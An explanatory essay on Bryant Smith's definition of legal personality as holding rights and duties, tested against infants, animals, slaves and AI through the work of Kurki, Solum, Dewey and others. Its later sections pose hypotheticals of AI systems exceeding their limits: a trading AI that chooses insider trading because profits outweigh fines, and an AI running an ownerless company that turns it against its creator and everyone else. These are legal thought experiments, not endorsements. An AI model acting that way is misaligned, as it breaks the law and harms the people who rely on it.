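# Bryant Smith's definition of legal personality and the debate over AI personhood

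## What did Bryant Smith mean by legal personality?

Legal personality, or legal personhood, is the status of counting as a person in law. Human beings have it, and so do companies, states and cities. In a 1928 *Yale Law Journal* article called "Legal Personality", the American legal scholar Bryant Smith defined a legal person as a subject of rights and duties. Lawyers still quote him, lately in arguments about artificial intelligence. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) cites the definition while examining statutes in Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) that forbid the recognition of AI systems, animals and parts of nature as persons. What such a law forbids depends on what "person" means, which is a separate question from whether an AI system ought to be one.

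Courts need a word for anything that can owe or be owed a debt, own property, or be a party to a lawsuit, whether it is a human being or a company, and they use "person." If Maria borrows money from Ali in her own name to open a bakery, she is the debtor, and Ali can sue her. If she first sets up a company and the company borrows the money, the company is the debtor, and it still owes Ali the money even if Maria sells her shares and moves abroad.

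### Having rights, or being able to have them

Smith's article begins, "To be a legal person is to be the subject of rights and duties." He inferred, as Liebman quotes him, that to confer rights or impose duties is "to confer legal personality". On this account, a legislature that gives an entity a single legal right makes it a person, even if no legislator used the word or had the idea in mind. The inference also replaces the "and" of Smith's opening sentence with "or", so a single right or a single duty is enough.

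Many summaries instead define a person as an entity with the *capacity* for rights and duties. Folková (2024), in *Beyond Dualism(s)*, describes the traditional view this way. The capacity definition is easy to attribute to Smith because it appears in his article. He called "legal personality is the capacity for legal relations" "perhaps the most satisfactory" wording, but then rejected it.

Wiley Rutledge, a law professor in St. Louis who later sat on the US Supreme Court, described the passage a year after it appeared. According to Rutledge (1929), in *Legal Personality*, Smith disliked the word "capacity" because it suggests that a subject could have "a capacity for legal relations without yet having become a party" to any. Smith preferred to call personality "an abstraction of which legal relations are predicated", or to use the word for the state of anyone who is "a party to legal relations".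 So the article contains both the capacity and holding versions of the definition, but Smith endorsed only the holding version, on which a person actually has rights or duties.

If the law is ready to treat an entity as a right-holder but the entity has no rights or duties yet, a defender of the capacity version would already call it a person, but Smith would not. In the capacity version, an entity needs the status of a person before it can have any rights, whereas for Smith the rights or duties come first and "person" is a name for whatever has them.

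Smith thought the main purpose of legal personality, whoever or whatever receives it, is to help organised society regulate human conduct. On that view, it makes sense for a non-human to be a legal person. Treating a company as a debtor, for example, is a way of governing the people who run it and deal with it. None of the definitions that Rutledge collected, including Smith's, limits personality to human beings, and all but one of the writers accepted that it sometimes extends to things such as ships, idols and masses of property. They also agreed that a human being could lack it. The slave was the standard example, although Rutledge doubted that any society had ever stripped a human being of every legal relation. His doubt raises a problem for a definition under which a single duty is enough to make someone a person, because slaves might then qualify.

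### Four versions of one definition

Smith's definition belongs to a large family. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, calls it the Orthodox View, and distinguishes four ways of stating it. Something is a legal person if and only if:

1. it has legal rights or legal duties (the Rights-or-Duties View);
2. it has legal rights as well as legal duties (the Rights-and-Duties View);
3. it has the capacity for rights, duties or both (the Capacity-for-Rights View);
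4. it *is* a set of rights or duties (the Legal-Persons-as-Rights-and-Duties View).

Kurki, a legal theorist at the University of Helsinki, rejects all of these views and proposes a Bundle Theory, in which legal personhood consists of many separable legal positions and a person need not have all of them.

Smith held the Rights-or-Duties View, as did John Chipman Gray, the American jurist whose *The Nature and Sources of the Law* (1909) is the usual source for the definition in English. Gray's best-known phrase is "a subject of legal rights and duties", but Liebman points out that Gray went on to say that someone with only rights or only duties would still be a person in the eye of the law. John Salmond, a New Zealand jurist of the same period, also wrote "or", but he belongs under the Capacity-for-Rights View because he defined a person as "any being whom the law regards as capable of rights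 or duties".

The Rights-and-Duties View has had more success in court. In 2014 a New York court refused to recognise a chimpanzee as a person, partly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties, and claimed that the law had "consistently" defined personhood by rights and duties together. According to Kurki, the chimpanzee's advocates replied that many of the scholars the court cited had explicitly accepted either rights or duties as sufficient. The court's definition also implies that babies are not legal persons if they cannot bear legal responsibilities, which few people would accept. Smith's second sentence shows that he did not share the court's view, though his first, read alone, could suggest that he did.

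When lawyers speak of the "capacity" for rights (*Rechtsfähigkeit* in German), they usually mean a status that the legal system gives someone by treating them as a potential right-holder. A newborn has that status in full without being able to do anything with it. A philosopher might instead use the word to ask whether a baby, or a dog, is the kind of being that could have rights at all. Kurki finds the legal sense especially dominant in the civil-law tradition of continental Europe, where some codes name the status explicitly.

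Hans Kelsen, the Austrian legal philosopher, took the most radical position. He held that the human being belongs to biology, while "person is a concept of jurisprudence, of the analysis of legal norms". On his view, the legal person is distinct from Maria, the woman of flesh and blood. It is only a set of legal relations, such as a debt to Ali and the ownership of some shares, with no separate holder. Smith's phrase about an abstraction "of which legal relations are predicated" comes close to this, but he still seems to separate the relations from the thing that has them. It is hard to tell from the word "abstraction" how real he thought that thing was.

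Kurki traces the Orthodox View's strict division between persons and things to early modern scholars, beginning with the French humanist Hugues Doneau in the sixteenth century. Kant and Hegel gave the division a prominent place in their philosophies, and the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny gave it its most influential legal form. John Austin, who had studied in Bonn, brought it into English legal thought. Lawyers often credit the Orthodox View to ancient Rome, and in particular to the jurist Gaius, who divided his textbook into persons, things and actions. Kurki thinks this is most likely a mistake. Gaius was arranging material for teaching, and his law of persons deals with questions such as whether someone is a Roman or the head of a family. He also discussed slaves under both persons and things, which he could hardly have done if he had thought that the two excluded each other.

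Rutledge traced Gray's wording to the Oxford jurist Thomas Erskine Holland, and through him to Savigny and other continental writers. These writers had often defined a person simply as the bearer of a right. Holland added duties to the definition, a change Rutledge called an "improvement" in ironic quotation marks.

### Dewey and the emptiness of the word

A definition like Smith's leaves open what an entity must be like to have rights. John Dewey, the American philosopher, had defended this approach in the same journal two years earlier. In *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, Dewey (1926) wrote that "person" "signifies what law makes it signify". He borrowed a phrase from the English historian F. W. Maitland, who had called the corporation a "right-and-duty-bearing unit". Maitland had noticed that many legal statements about x and y are true whether x and y are two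 men, two corporations or one of each, though there are exceptions, since a corporation cannot marry. Dewey proposed that "person" could be a synonym for such a unit. Its meaning in psychology or morals would then be as irrelevant to the law as the ordinary meaning of "dry" is to a dry wine.

Dewey complained that jurists kept bringing back the philosophical questions they claimed to have left out. The French jurist Léon Michoud declared that the legal person was a purely legal notion, and then asked which beings were "of such a nature" that rights could belong to them. That question revives the old disputes about will, reason and the self, and Dewey observed that courts had long managed without settling them.

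If nothing about an entity's nature matters, it is unclear why trees and molecules are not legal subjects. Dewey answered this objection by preferring to define a thing by its effects on other things rather than by an inner essence, as in the older approach inherited from Greek logic. A tree affects people, but it behaves the same whether or not anyone assigns it rights and duties. People and corporations act differently, or have different social consequences, depending on the rights and duties they have. Whether to call everything with this characteristic a "person" is a question of vocabulary, separate from the factual question of which things have it.

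Dewey's notion of legal personality is therefore less empty than his slogan suggests. He dropped the search for an essence, but he still required rights and duties to affect what the entity does or brings about. Smith's formula has no such requirement, so on his wording a statute that gave a tree a right would by itself make the tree a person.

### What counts as a right

The clarity of Smith's definition depends on the word "right", which lawyers use for several different things. Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist of the early twentieth century, separated them. Kurki illustrates one distinction with Jane, who has a right to look at her neighbour's garden from her house. The neighbour has no duty to preserve her view and may put up a tall fence. Jane's right is a liberty, which means only that she does no wrong by looking. A claim-right consists in someone else's duty to the holder. Many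 theorists treat claim-rights as the central kind of right, and some would use the word "right" only for them. Smith's preferred phrase, "a party to legal relations", seems wider, since a liberty is also a legal relation in Hohfeld's scheme. Kurki lists it as an open question for the Orthodox View whether a liberty is enough to make its holder a person.

Theorists also disagree about what makes a claim-right belong to someone. If Maria owes Ali money, everyone agrees that he has a right to it. According to the will theory, he has that right because he controls Maria's duty, meaning he can demand payment or waive the debt. According to the interest theory, he has it because her duty serves his interests, since money generally benefits the person who receives it.

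Now suppose that Ali dies and his baby daughter inherits the debt owed to him. She cannot demand or waive payment. On the interest theory, she still has a right to the money because payment is good for her. On the strict form of the will theory, she has no such right, though a guardian may have a power to act for her. Anyone who combines that form with Smith's definition would need to find another right or duty to count the baby as a person. The definition does not settle which theory is correct, so two lawyers can both accept it in full and still disagree about who or what is a person.

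### Solum brings the definition to AI

The discussion of AI began with Gray's wording of the definition rather than Smith's. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, treated Gray's account as the classical one and concluded from it that asking whether an entity should be a legal person means asking whether it can and should have some set of legal rights and duties. Companies and human beings are both legal persons but have different sets of rights, although legal persons can usually own property, sue and be sued. Solum added that legal personality does not determine whether an entity has moral rights. For example, a company's constitutional right to free speech does not show that the company has a moral right to it.

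Gray was uneasy about extending the word "person". He knew that legal systems had given rights to temples and put ships on trial, but he saw little point in imposing a duty on a thing that can neither understand the law nor act on it. He also thought it was a fiction to call an entity a person unless it had "intelligence" and "will". Solum noted that these are among the attributes in dispute in the debate over whether artificial intelligence is possible. Solum also answered Gray's doubt about such duties by pointing out that if a law made a tree liable for the damage done by a falling branch, somebody would call the tree trimmers. Smith, who took the purpose of personality to be regulating human conduct, could have accepted this reasoning. It fits less well with Dewey's test, because the liability does not change what the tree does.

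Solum then applied the question to a trustee, someone who manages property for another's benefit. In his example, a computer program at first helps a human trustee run many simple trusts. Later, people who set up trusts begin to require the trustee to follow the program's investment decisions, because trusts do worse when the human overrides it. Finally, someone leaves out the human, perhaps to save the fee or avoid embezzlement, and names the program as trustee.

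American trust law already allows governments and corporations to serve as trustees, so a trustee need not be human, though corporations do have human directors. Solum thought the first question was whether the program was competent. He considered the objections that a program could not compensate the beneficiaries or be punished if it failed in its duties, and that a trustee sometimes has to make judgments that may be beyond any program. Both objections concern whether to give a program a trustee's duties, and a lawyer could accept either one and still use Gray's definition unchanged.

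## Does the definition fit what the law already does?

Kurki's main objection to the Orthodox View has nothing to do with computers. It concerns babies, animals and slaves, whose status most lawyers regard as settled. He argues that three widely accepted claims cannot all be true:

1. Legal persons are the holders of legal rights or duties.
2. An entity holds a right when someone else's duty serves its interests (the interest theory), or when it can enforce or waive that duty (the will theory).
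3. Infants are legal persons, whereas animals are not and American slaves were not.

### Infants, animals and slaves

A law against beating dogs gives people a duty that benefits dogs. On the interest theory, dogs therefore have a right, so Smith's formula makes them legal persons, though hardly any lawyer believes they are. Slaves in the United States also had some protection of this kind. *Why Things Can Hold Rights* (Kurki, 2017) adds the example of the foetus, which benefits from bans on certain forms of abortion although most jurists do not count it as a person.

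The will theory excludes dogs and foetuses as legal persons because they cannot enforce or waive rights, but it excludes newborn babies for the same reason. It also includes slaves, because they could appeal against criminal convictions, which Kurki counts as a right even on the will theory.

The table combines Smith's formula with each theory, looking only at rights.

| | Interest theory | Will theory | Usual view |
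|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | Person | Not a person (conflict) | Person |
| Animal under a cruelty law | Person (conflict) | Not a person | Not a person |
| Foetus | Person (conflict) | Not a person | Not a person |
| American slave | Person (conflict) | Person (conflict) | Not a person |

A supporter of the will theory might argue that a baby is a legal person because she has duties. Adults can make contracts in a baby's name, and these may give her duties that a representative has to perform. But then a baby would become a person only when somebody signed a contract for her.

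The legal theory journal *Revus* devoted a *Symposium on the theory of legal personhood* (2021) to Kurki's book. In one contribution, *Animals, slaves, and beyond*, Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu (2021) object to his choice of test cases. They argue that a grossly immoral belief need not serve as a reference point for defining a concept, even if people once widely accepted it. Kurki could answer that he is describing how the law treated slaves, however wicked the treatment was. Even without slaves as a test case, infants and animals are enough to produce the conflict.

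Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu also make the more serious complaint that the mismatch depends on contestable readings of the law. Fasel (2021), in *Shaving Ockham*, another review from the symposium, notes that continental European lawyers do not commonly say that animals have rights just because people have duties to treat them well. A lawyer who denies that animals have such rights still has to explain why a baby has a right not to be beaten and a dog does not, since neither can enforce the duty and both benefit from it. Neither the interest theory nor the will theory explains this difference, so Kurki's objection succeeds against anyone who holds either theory, and anyone else needs a different account of rights.

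### The slave who stole a letter

Smith defines legal personality by duties as well as rights, and American courts held slaves to the criminal law. In *United States v. Amy* (1859), a federal court in Virginia had to decide whether a law that applied to "any person" covered a slave. Amy, who belonged to Samuel Hairston of Patrick County, had stolen a letter from a post office, and the penalty was two to ten years in prison.

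Hairston's lawyer, John Howard, did not dispute the slave's guilt. He argued that a slave was "not a legal person, but a thing", with neither rights nor obligations. He admitted that states punished slaves, but said they did so as discipline, not because the slave had broken a legal duty. A prison sentence would also have deprived Hairston of her labour, and Howard suggested whipping her instead.

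Chief Justice Roger Taney, who wrote the *Dred Scott* decision, rejected the argument and let the conviction stand. He wrote that a slave was "a person, and also property". The Constitution called slaves "persons" even in the clauses that protected slave ownership. He added that if the postal law did not cover slaves, criminals could train them to rob the mails.

Kurki treats the position of slaves as a grey area. They were legal persons for criminal liability but not for most other purposes, and he thinks the Orthodox View struggles to explain this mixture. A defender of Smith can fairly reply that Amy's case supports Smith's definition, since she had a duty to obey the postal law and the court called her a person. The definition also allows a person to be property. Many holders of the Orthodox View add that persons and things are mutually exclusive, and Amy's case counts against only that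 added claim.

*United States v. Amy* also shows how little Smith's definition guarantees. Taney observed that a slave could not own property or make a contract, and he doubted that a court could lawfully imprison one for not paying a fine. The Federal Judicial Center's *Chief Justice Roger Brooke Taney, United States v. Amy (1859)* describes his reasoning as placing obligations on enslaved people while giving legal rights only to slaveholders.

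### Requiring both rights and duties

A definition that requires both rights and duties would exclude someone who had only duties. It would also exclude animals, and the New York court used it for that purpose in 2014. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American animal rights organisation, had applied on behalf of Tommy, a chimpanzee living on his owners' property in Gloversville, for a writ of habeas corpus, which a "person" can use to challenge an unlawful detention. It submitted expert statements that chimpanzees are autonomous and self-aware.

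In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, Peters (2014) wrote for a unanimous court that society grants rights to those who accept responsibilities in exchange. She supported the requirement of both rights and duties partly with Salmond's definition, which she took from *Black's Law Dictionary*. The dictionary has "rights and duties" where Salmond wrote "rights or duties".

Peters dealt with infants in a footnote, conceding that some humans are less able to bear duties than others but adding that "collectively, human beings possess the unique ability to bear legal responsibility". This changes the definition so that a baby counts as a person because other members of her species can bear duties, whether or not she has any herself. The court would need a reason to judge individuals by their species rather than by a wider group, since Tommy is a primate and some primates, namely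 humans, can bear duties. The idea of an exchange between rights and responsibilities does not provide that reason, because babies have not agreed to anything.

In *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*, Wise called the court's requirement unprecedented. He was a lawyer for Tommy's side, but the problem with infants does not depend on his view of the precedents.

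The opinion also shows a problem with Smith's looser version. To show that animals were not defenceless, Peters listed New York laws against torturing them, abandoning them in public places and transporting them by rail without food and rest. On the interest theory, such laws give Tommy rights, so Smith's formula would have made him a legal person before anyone went to court, but that status would not have freed him. His lawyers did not even allege that his owners had broken the laws on keeping wild animals.

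### The capacity to have rights

The capacity version seems to fit the law on newborns, who have the legal status of potential right-holders, but it still conflicts with the law on animals if the interest theory is right. Under that theory, a dog already has a right and so must be able to have one, yet the law does not give it the status of a potential right-holder.

Kurki also objects to the capacity version by imagining a wonamed Solveig who can make contracts and own property, but whom anyone may hit or kill without legal consequences. The capacity version makes her a legal person, which Kurki finds "somewhat strange". A defender could accept that she is a person and say that the law treats her appallingly. Someone who wants "person" to mean only a possible party to legal relations may not share Kurki's intuition.

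He is more persuasive about where the capacity version comes from. He traces it to private law, which lets people acquire rights and duties by making agreements or by injuring one another. When Maria registers her bakery as a company, the company can borrow money and own an oven, although it has not yet done either, so it makes sense to say that registration gave it a capacity.

In criminal law, by contrast, Solveig is protected once a legislature makes it a crime to kill or hit her, and on the interest theory she then has a right. A separate declaration that she "can hold rights within criminal law" would add nothing. Other declarations would make a difference, such as one recognising her as a victim in criminal proceedings or allowing her to sue. Kurki concludes that personhood consists partly of capacities and partly of rights and duties that someone actually has.

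Gindis defended the capacity version in *Legal Personhood and the Firm*, before Kurki's book appeared. He argues that people confuse three meanings of "person": a human being, a responsible agent, and a point to which the law attaches rights and duties. Only the last is the legal meaning, and it fits the Latin *persona*, an actor's mask. On this view, a legal person is anything with "the capacity to attract legal relations". The definition explains why a company can keep its assets and honour its contracts while its members come and go, without implying that the company thinks or feels.

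Gindis could say that Solveig's case seems strange only because readers picture a human being. But he emphasises the capacities to own property, make contracts and take part in lawsuits, which is where Kurki agrees that the idea works. Gindis does not explain how it applies to protections under criminal law. He also writes that Roman slaves eventually acquired some limited rights without becoming persons in the sense that mattered at the time, but that sense involved freedom, citizenship and family rights, which is much more than the sense he recommends includes.

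Fasel's review comes closest to defending the Orthodox View when it suggests that the view might be correct for private law and a different account correct for public law. He cites a 2020 decision of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court about a citizens' initiative to give primates fundamental rights. The court found that the Swiss Civil Code's definition of a person, which opponents of the initiative could point to, did not govern every area of Swiss law. If Fasel is right, Kurki's criminal law examples limit where the capacity version applies but do not refute it.

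### A law against cruelty to robots

Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, a chapter of *A Theory of Legal Personhood*, applies the objection to AI. He imagines a society that worries about how humanoid household robots are treated because people think the robots feel pain. The legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act prohibiting some especially gratuitous acts of cruelty. On the interest theory, the robots now have rights, which makes them legal persons under Smith's formula, even though their owners can still sell them or switch them off.

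Kurki adds the condition that the robots must have ultimate value, meaning that they matter for their own sake. Otherwise, people would have duties concerning the robots but would not owe those duties to them, and the Act would give the robots no rights. The example therefore shows that if robots can be wronged, a modest welfare law is enough to make them persons under Smith's formula, but not that every law protecting a machine would do so.

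Kurki suggests that a legal system could make AI systems criminally liable without giving them any rights, and punish disobedience by disabling them. He compares this to the criminal liability of slaves. Under Smith's formula, having such duties would make an AI system a person, as it did Amy.

One reply is to accept these results. Dogs and robots would be legal persons in a thin sense, which would not entitle them to freedom, property or access to the courts. Smith could have accepted this comfortably, since he used "person" as a name for any party to legal relations. The position is consistent, and the fact that most lawyers disagree does not refute it. But lawyers could then infer much less from the word "person" than they expect to. A court deciding whether Tommy could use habeas corpus would need a further test. Siltala (2021), in *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas*, would probably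 not mind, because he asks what the concept of legal personhood is for and recommends looking at the specific rights and duties that the law allocates.

Fasel would narrow the definition. On his Fundamental Rights View, a legal person is a holder of fundamental rights. These rights protect basic interests, do not easily give way to competing interests, and can be enforced in court by the holder or a representative. Infants have fundamental rights, but slaves did not, and animals have only "thin" rights. The Robot Welfare Act would not make robots legal persons, but a law that protected their lives and let someone sue on their behalf might.

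According to Fasel, two leading animal rights lawyers, Steven Wise and Gary Francione, already held this view. Kurki had classed both as Orthodox, but Wise wrote that cruelty laws in some places had already created "legal claim-rights" for animals, and Francione distinguished such rights from those that treat their holder as an end. Even if Fasel reads them correctly, their view does not support Smith's definition, under which any right or duty is enough.

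The Fundamental Rights View is simpler than Kurki's Bundle Theory, but it has difficulty accounting for companies. Fasel says they qualify because many legal systems give them certain fundamental rights, such as the right to property. Kurki says, admitting that he is generalising, that fundamental rights law in Europe typically does not cover corporations, though they are legal persons there. If a right to property is enough for a company, it may also be enough for Solveig. Fasel also sets duties aside, so his view does not cover the sense in which Taney called Amy a person.

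### Legal subjects and legal persons

Kurki has since offered the Orthodox View a partial compromise, inspired by the Polish legal theorist Tomasz Pietrzykowski. Anything that holds at least one legal right or duty is a legal *subject*, but a legal *person* needs considerably more, as the Bundle Theory describes. Dogs under a cruelty law, robots under the Robot Welfare Act and Amy would all be legal subjects, but that would not settle whether they were persons.

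Kurki also applies the term to particular areas of law. A baby is a subject of contract law because she can be a party to a contract, although she cannot make one herself. An animal cannot be a party to a contract, but it can be a subject of animal welfare law.

The compromise works best with the interest theory. On the strict will theory, a baby with no duties also holds no claim-rights, so she might be a legal person without being a legal subject, which would be odd. The compromise also requires some lawyers to change their vocabulary. In continental Europe, the usual terms for a legal person often translate as "legal subject" or "subject of rights", and lawyers there treat these as synonyms for "legal person". Fasel doubts the change is worthwhile. If the New York court had granted Tommy's petition, Kurki would have preferred to call him a "subject of habeas corpus", but courts and advocates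 already speak of a "person for the purposes of habeas corpus" without difficulty.

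## What does Kurki's Bundle Theory say about AI systems?

If a single right or duty makes something only a legal subject, a legal person must have something more. Kurki explains this by comparing legal personhood with ownership. A homeowner can normally use, sell and demolish her house, but she still owns it if a preservation order forbids her to demolish it. Kurki argues that legal personhood also consists of many separable legal positions, which he calls incidents. Active incidents require an ability to act, but passive ones don't, so even an infant can have them.

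| Incident | Kind | What it involves | Infant | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental protections | Passive | Protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity | Yes | Yes |
| Special rights | Passive | Rights against particular people, for example under a contract | Yes | Yes |
| Owning property | Passive | Being able to have money, land or goods | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom from ownership | Passive | Nobody can own the entity | Yes | Yes |
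| Standing | Passive | Being a party in court, if necessary through a representative | Yes | Yes |
| Victim status | Passive | Counting in criminal law as the victim of a crime | Yes | Yes |
| Legal harm | Passive | Being entitled to compensation for injuries | Yes | Yes |
| Legal competences | Active | Making contracts, suing and so on without a representative | No | Yes |
| Legal responsibility | Active | Being liable for crimes and for injuries to others | No | Yes |

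Ali's baby daughter, who inherited the right to collect Maria's debt, has all the passive incidents. A guardian can sue for the money in her name, and anyone who injures her may have to compensate her. But she has none of the active incidents, so no court would convict her of a crime. Maria does have active incidents, since she can make her own contracts and is liable for breaking them.

Kurki calls personhood a cluster property, meaning that it depends on "a weighted list of criteria, none of which alone is necessary or sufficient" (quoted in Hermansson 2023, *Structuring Concepts of Legal Personhood*). Letting someone sue in a dog's name would therefore not by itself make the dog a person, and an adult in a coma is still a person despite being unable to make contracts. Kurki also treats being a thing as a cluster property, which consists mainly in being something people can own. An entity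 can be partly a person and partly a thing, or neither, like medieval outlaws in England and Sweden, who lost their rights but could not be owned.

A 2025 series of posts on the forum LessWrong uses the name "bundle theory" for a different idea from Kurki's, which can mislead readers of the AI debate. In those posts, it means that rights come with duties, so anyone who claims the right to sue, for example, must also obey the court when somebody else sues them. Kurki's theory has no such requirement, and infants have many of his incidents of legal personhood without bearing any responsibility.

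### Three reasons to give an AI legal positions

Which incidents matter for an AI depends on the reason for giving it a legal status. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* distinguishes three contexts. In the first, the AI has ultimate value and needs protection for its own sake. The Robot Welfare Act would not be enough to make household robots persons, but Kurki thinks they would probably qualify if people could no longer own them and the law treated trying to shut one down as attempted homicide. Such a robot could be a purely passive person, like an infant.

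The second context is responsibility. Kurki imagines an AI that trades shares, calculates that the profits of insider trading outweigh the risk of a fine, and gets caught. Its programmers may not have been able to predict this, especially if it learned its behaviour from data. He argues that the law could still deter such a system even if it did not fear punishment or care about itself, as long as it recognised that paying a fine or being disabled would interfere with its goals.

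The third context is commerce, where the main incidents are special rights, ownership and legal competences. According to Kurki, an AI can make a contract without any inner experience of understanding if its business partners can rely on it to adjust its behaviour to what it has signed. Giving it these powers might make trade more efficient or allocate risk better, and would not imply that the AI mattered for its own sake.

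### Separateness and independence

Lawyers often sort commercial AI systems into tools, representatives and legal persons. Kurki finds this too crude because it conflates whose assets and debts are involved with who has the final say over a transaction.

Kurki answers the first question with the idea of a legal platform, a named set of connected legal positions that is separate from other sets. Jane Smith has one platform under her own name, and because its positions are connected, she can lose her house over a bad contract. If she founds "Jane Smith, Inc.", she controls a second platform, and she does not normally have to pay its debts. She can sell the company, whereas the platform in her own name stays with her for life. A legal person is a being with a certain status, and a platform is a legal construct that such a being can use. Kurki therefore denies that a one-person company is a separate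 legal person, although most lawyers would call it one.

The second question concerns supervision. In places where minors can own property, a teenager's savings are separate from her father's, and his creditors cannot normally claim them. As her guardian, though, he can partly control how she spends the money, so her platform is separate but she is not independent. Kurki divides each scale into three levels for AI systems.

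| Scale | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separateness | *Unity*: the AI has no platform apart from its owner's | *Partial separation*: the AI controls a partly separate platform, but the arrangement is revocable | *Total separation*: the AI's platform is completely separate, and the arrangement is irrevocable |
| Independence | *Assimilation*: everything the AI does counts as the owner's act | *Dependency*: someone can, for example, cancel the AI's contracts afterwards | *Independency*: the AI acts without legal supervision |

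Kurki later added a scale for responsibility. At one end, the law treats any harm the AI causes as the owner's doing. In the middle, the AI is responsible in some cases, and someone else, such as its programmers, is responsible in others. At the other end, the AI is responsible in virtually every case. If it has to pay compensation, it also needs property of its own, which moves it up the scale of separateness.

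### From a trading program to a company without members

Investment banks use AI systems to buy and sell shares so quickly that most trades involve no human decision, but the law treats each trade as the bank's. Kurki places such an AI at unity and assimilation because it has no funds of its own and the bank is bound by any contract the AI enters. The scale of independence therefore measures how the law treats an AI's actions, so a system that runs for months without human help can still be at the bottom. Smith's formula leads to the same conclusion as the Bundle Theory, since the bank has all the rights and duties.

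The bank might prefer the law to treat the AI as its representative. Suppose the AI has seen the bank approve many similar contracts and wrongly infers that it would approve another one. The bank would have to honour the contract if the AI were only a tool, but if the AI were a representative, the bank might escape by showing that it had exceeded its authority. This arrangement is at the level of dependency, and it involves unity if only the bank can owe anything. If the AI itself can be liable to the disappointed customer, it would need money of its own, so the arrangement involves partial separation.

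Under Smith's definition, whether the AI is a person in this case depends on which duties and powers the law gives it. If it owed the customer compensation, it would have a duty and would therefore be a person. It would also be a person, even without any money, if the law imposed on it the duties that human representatives owe to the people they act for. If it had only the power to bind the bank, the answer would depend on whether that power is enough to make it "a party to legal relations", in Smith's phrase. On the Bundle Theory, the AI would not be a person in general in any of these cases, because it would still lack most of the incidents.

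Kurki's scales can be extended to AI agents that shop for ordinary consumers, though he does not discuss them. Suppose Maria's personal AI agent, which can make purchases through the accounts she connects to it, orders an oven for her bakery. If the law treats the agent as a tool, Maria is the buyer and owes the price, which puts the agent at unity and assimilation, alongside the bank's trading program. If the law treated it as a representative, she might not have to pay for an oven she had never authorised, and the agent would move up to dependency. A spending limit would not give it a separate platform, since the money would still be Maria's. Under Smith's formula, the agent is not a person as long as all the resulting rights and duties are hers.

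Suppose the bank sets up a subsidiary and lets an AI run it. This reduces the bank's risk, because the bank does not have to pay the subsidiary's debts. The separation is only partial, since the bank is still the shareholder and can end the arrangement. If a board can cancel large trades afterwards, the AI is at the level of dependency. If the bank has given up interfering in individual trades, the AI is independent, even though the bank could still shut the business down.

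Kurki likens the bank's AI-run subsidiary to the *peculium* of ancient Rome, a fund that a master let a slave manage. The slave could use the fund to trade and make contracts. The master owned whatever the slave acquired and was liable to the slave's creditors only up to the value of the fund, which he could take back at any time. Kurki concludes that the subsidiary is likewise an extension of the bank's own personhood, and that the AI exercises some incidents of personhood without becoming a person.

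Kurki thinks the Orthodox View would have to call the AI a person, because it can decide whether to sue over a debt or waive it, which gives it a right on the will theory, and because it has duties distinct from the bank's. But a defender of Smith can reply that these rights and duties are the subsidiary's. A human director who decides whether to sue a customer does not become the creditor. Kurki himself remarks that a slave who directed his master's company would not become a legal person by doing so. Smith's formula makes the subsidiary a person, but it makes the AI one only if the law attributes the subsidiary's rights and duties to the AI. The case is therefore weaker evidence against Smith than Kurki suggests.

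The most radical arrangement comes from Shawn Bayern, an American legal scholar, who argued that existing US law might already let an AI control a company that nobody owns. His method has three steps:

1. A contract can make legal consequences depend on almost anything, such as the temperature on a given day or the output of an algorithm.
2. The founder of a limited liability company can therefore sign an agreement that the company will have no board and will take whatever legal actions an AI determines.
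3. The founder then withdraws, and the company has no members.

A model statute for such companies allows them to exist without members for up to ninety days, for instance after a sole owner dies. Bayern argues that the founder can waive this limit in the agreement. Kurki takes no position on whether Bayern is right about American law and treats the case as a thought experiment.

Unlike in the bank example, nobody could revoke this arrangement or overrule the AI, so this case belongs at the top of both scales. Kurki accepts that the AI would be a legal person. He compares it to a slave who gained complete and irrevocable control of a company. She would be an unusual legal person, with a name like "Mary Inc." and no ability to marry, but he sees no reason to deny her the status. On Smith's formula, the company is certainly a person because it has rights and duties. Bayern also called the company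 "a new legal person". Whether the AI is a person as well depends again on whether the company's legal positions are also the AI's. Kurki says they are, because he regards the company as a platform that only the AI is left to use.

### Who is owed the $5,000?

Kurki's answer creates a difficulty for his theory. He holds that an entity normally needs ultimate value to have claim-rights, and the AI in Bayern's company has no ultimate value. But the company makes contracts, and the people who sign them owe duties to someone.

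Kurki's solution starts with the example of a foundation that exists to preserve an old manuscript. A board member may not care about the manuscript, but as an administrator she still has an interest in doing her work without interference, and that interest passes to her successor with the job. Kurki argues that an AI could have the same kind of interest if it did all the foundation's work. It would hold claim-rights only as administrator of a project that humans had thought worth setting up. If the foundation's rules required a newer system every five years, the old AI would lose its rights when it was replaced.

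Kurki extends this to business with the example of an unpopular property tycoon who wants to raise the value of his land in the Blackacre District, where nobody will deal with him. The tycoon founds AI Inc., gives it money and the purpose of promoting the local economy, and then withdraws by Bayern's method. Elisabeth signs a contract that obliges her to pay $5,000 into AI Inc.'s account. The tycoon is not her creditor, since he benefits from AI Inc.'s success only as any other local landowner does. Her failure to pay would immediately set back only AI Inc.'s goals, so Kurki concludes that the claim-right belongs to AI Inc. The AI holds the claim-right as administrator, much as the foundation's AI would.

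This works as long as the AI pursues the tycoon's project. Kurki supposes that the AI, perhaps because of a programming error, starts using the company in ways that harm its creator and everyone else. The human project that explained its interests is gone. He still thinks the AI would keep its claim-rights while the law went on recognising its contracts, because contracts would make little sense if some of their duties were owed to nobody. He adds that a legal system would probably be making a moral mistake if it allowed this.

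The extra argument is plausible, but it now relies on the premises that the law treats someone as Elisabeth's creditor and that there is no other candidate, rather than on the interests of the AI or of the people who set up the project. Smith could have made the same argument without any theory of ultimate value.

### The missing threshold

Folková, largely sympathetic to the Bundle Theory, observes that Kurki gives no clear minimum for legal personhood. Kurki answers that the incidents form a functional whole because they meet the needs of Western societies only in combination. He concedes that the Orthodox View draws clearer boundaries and is easier to explain.

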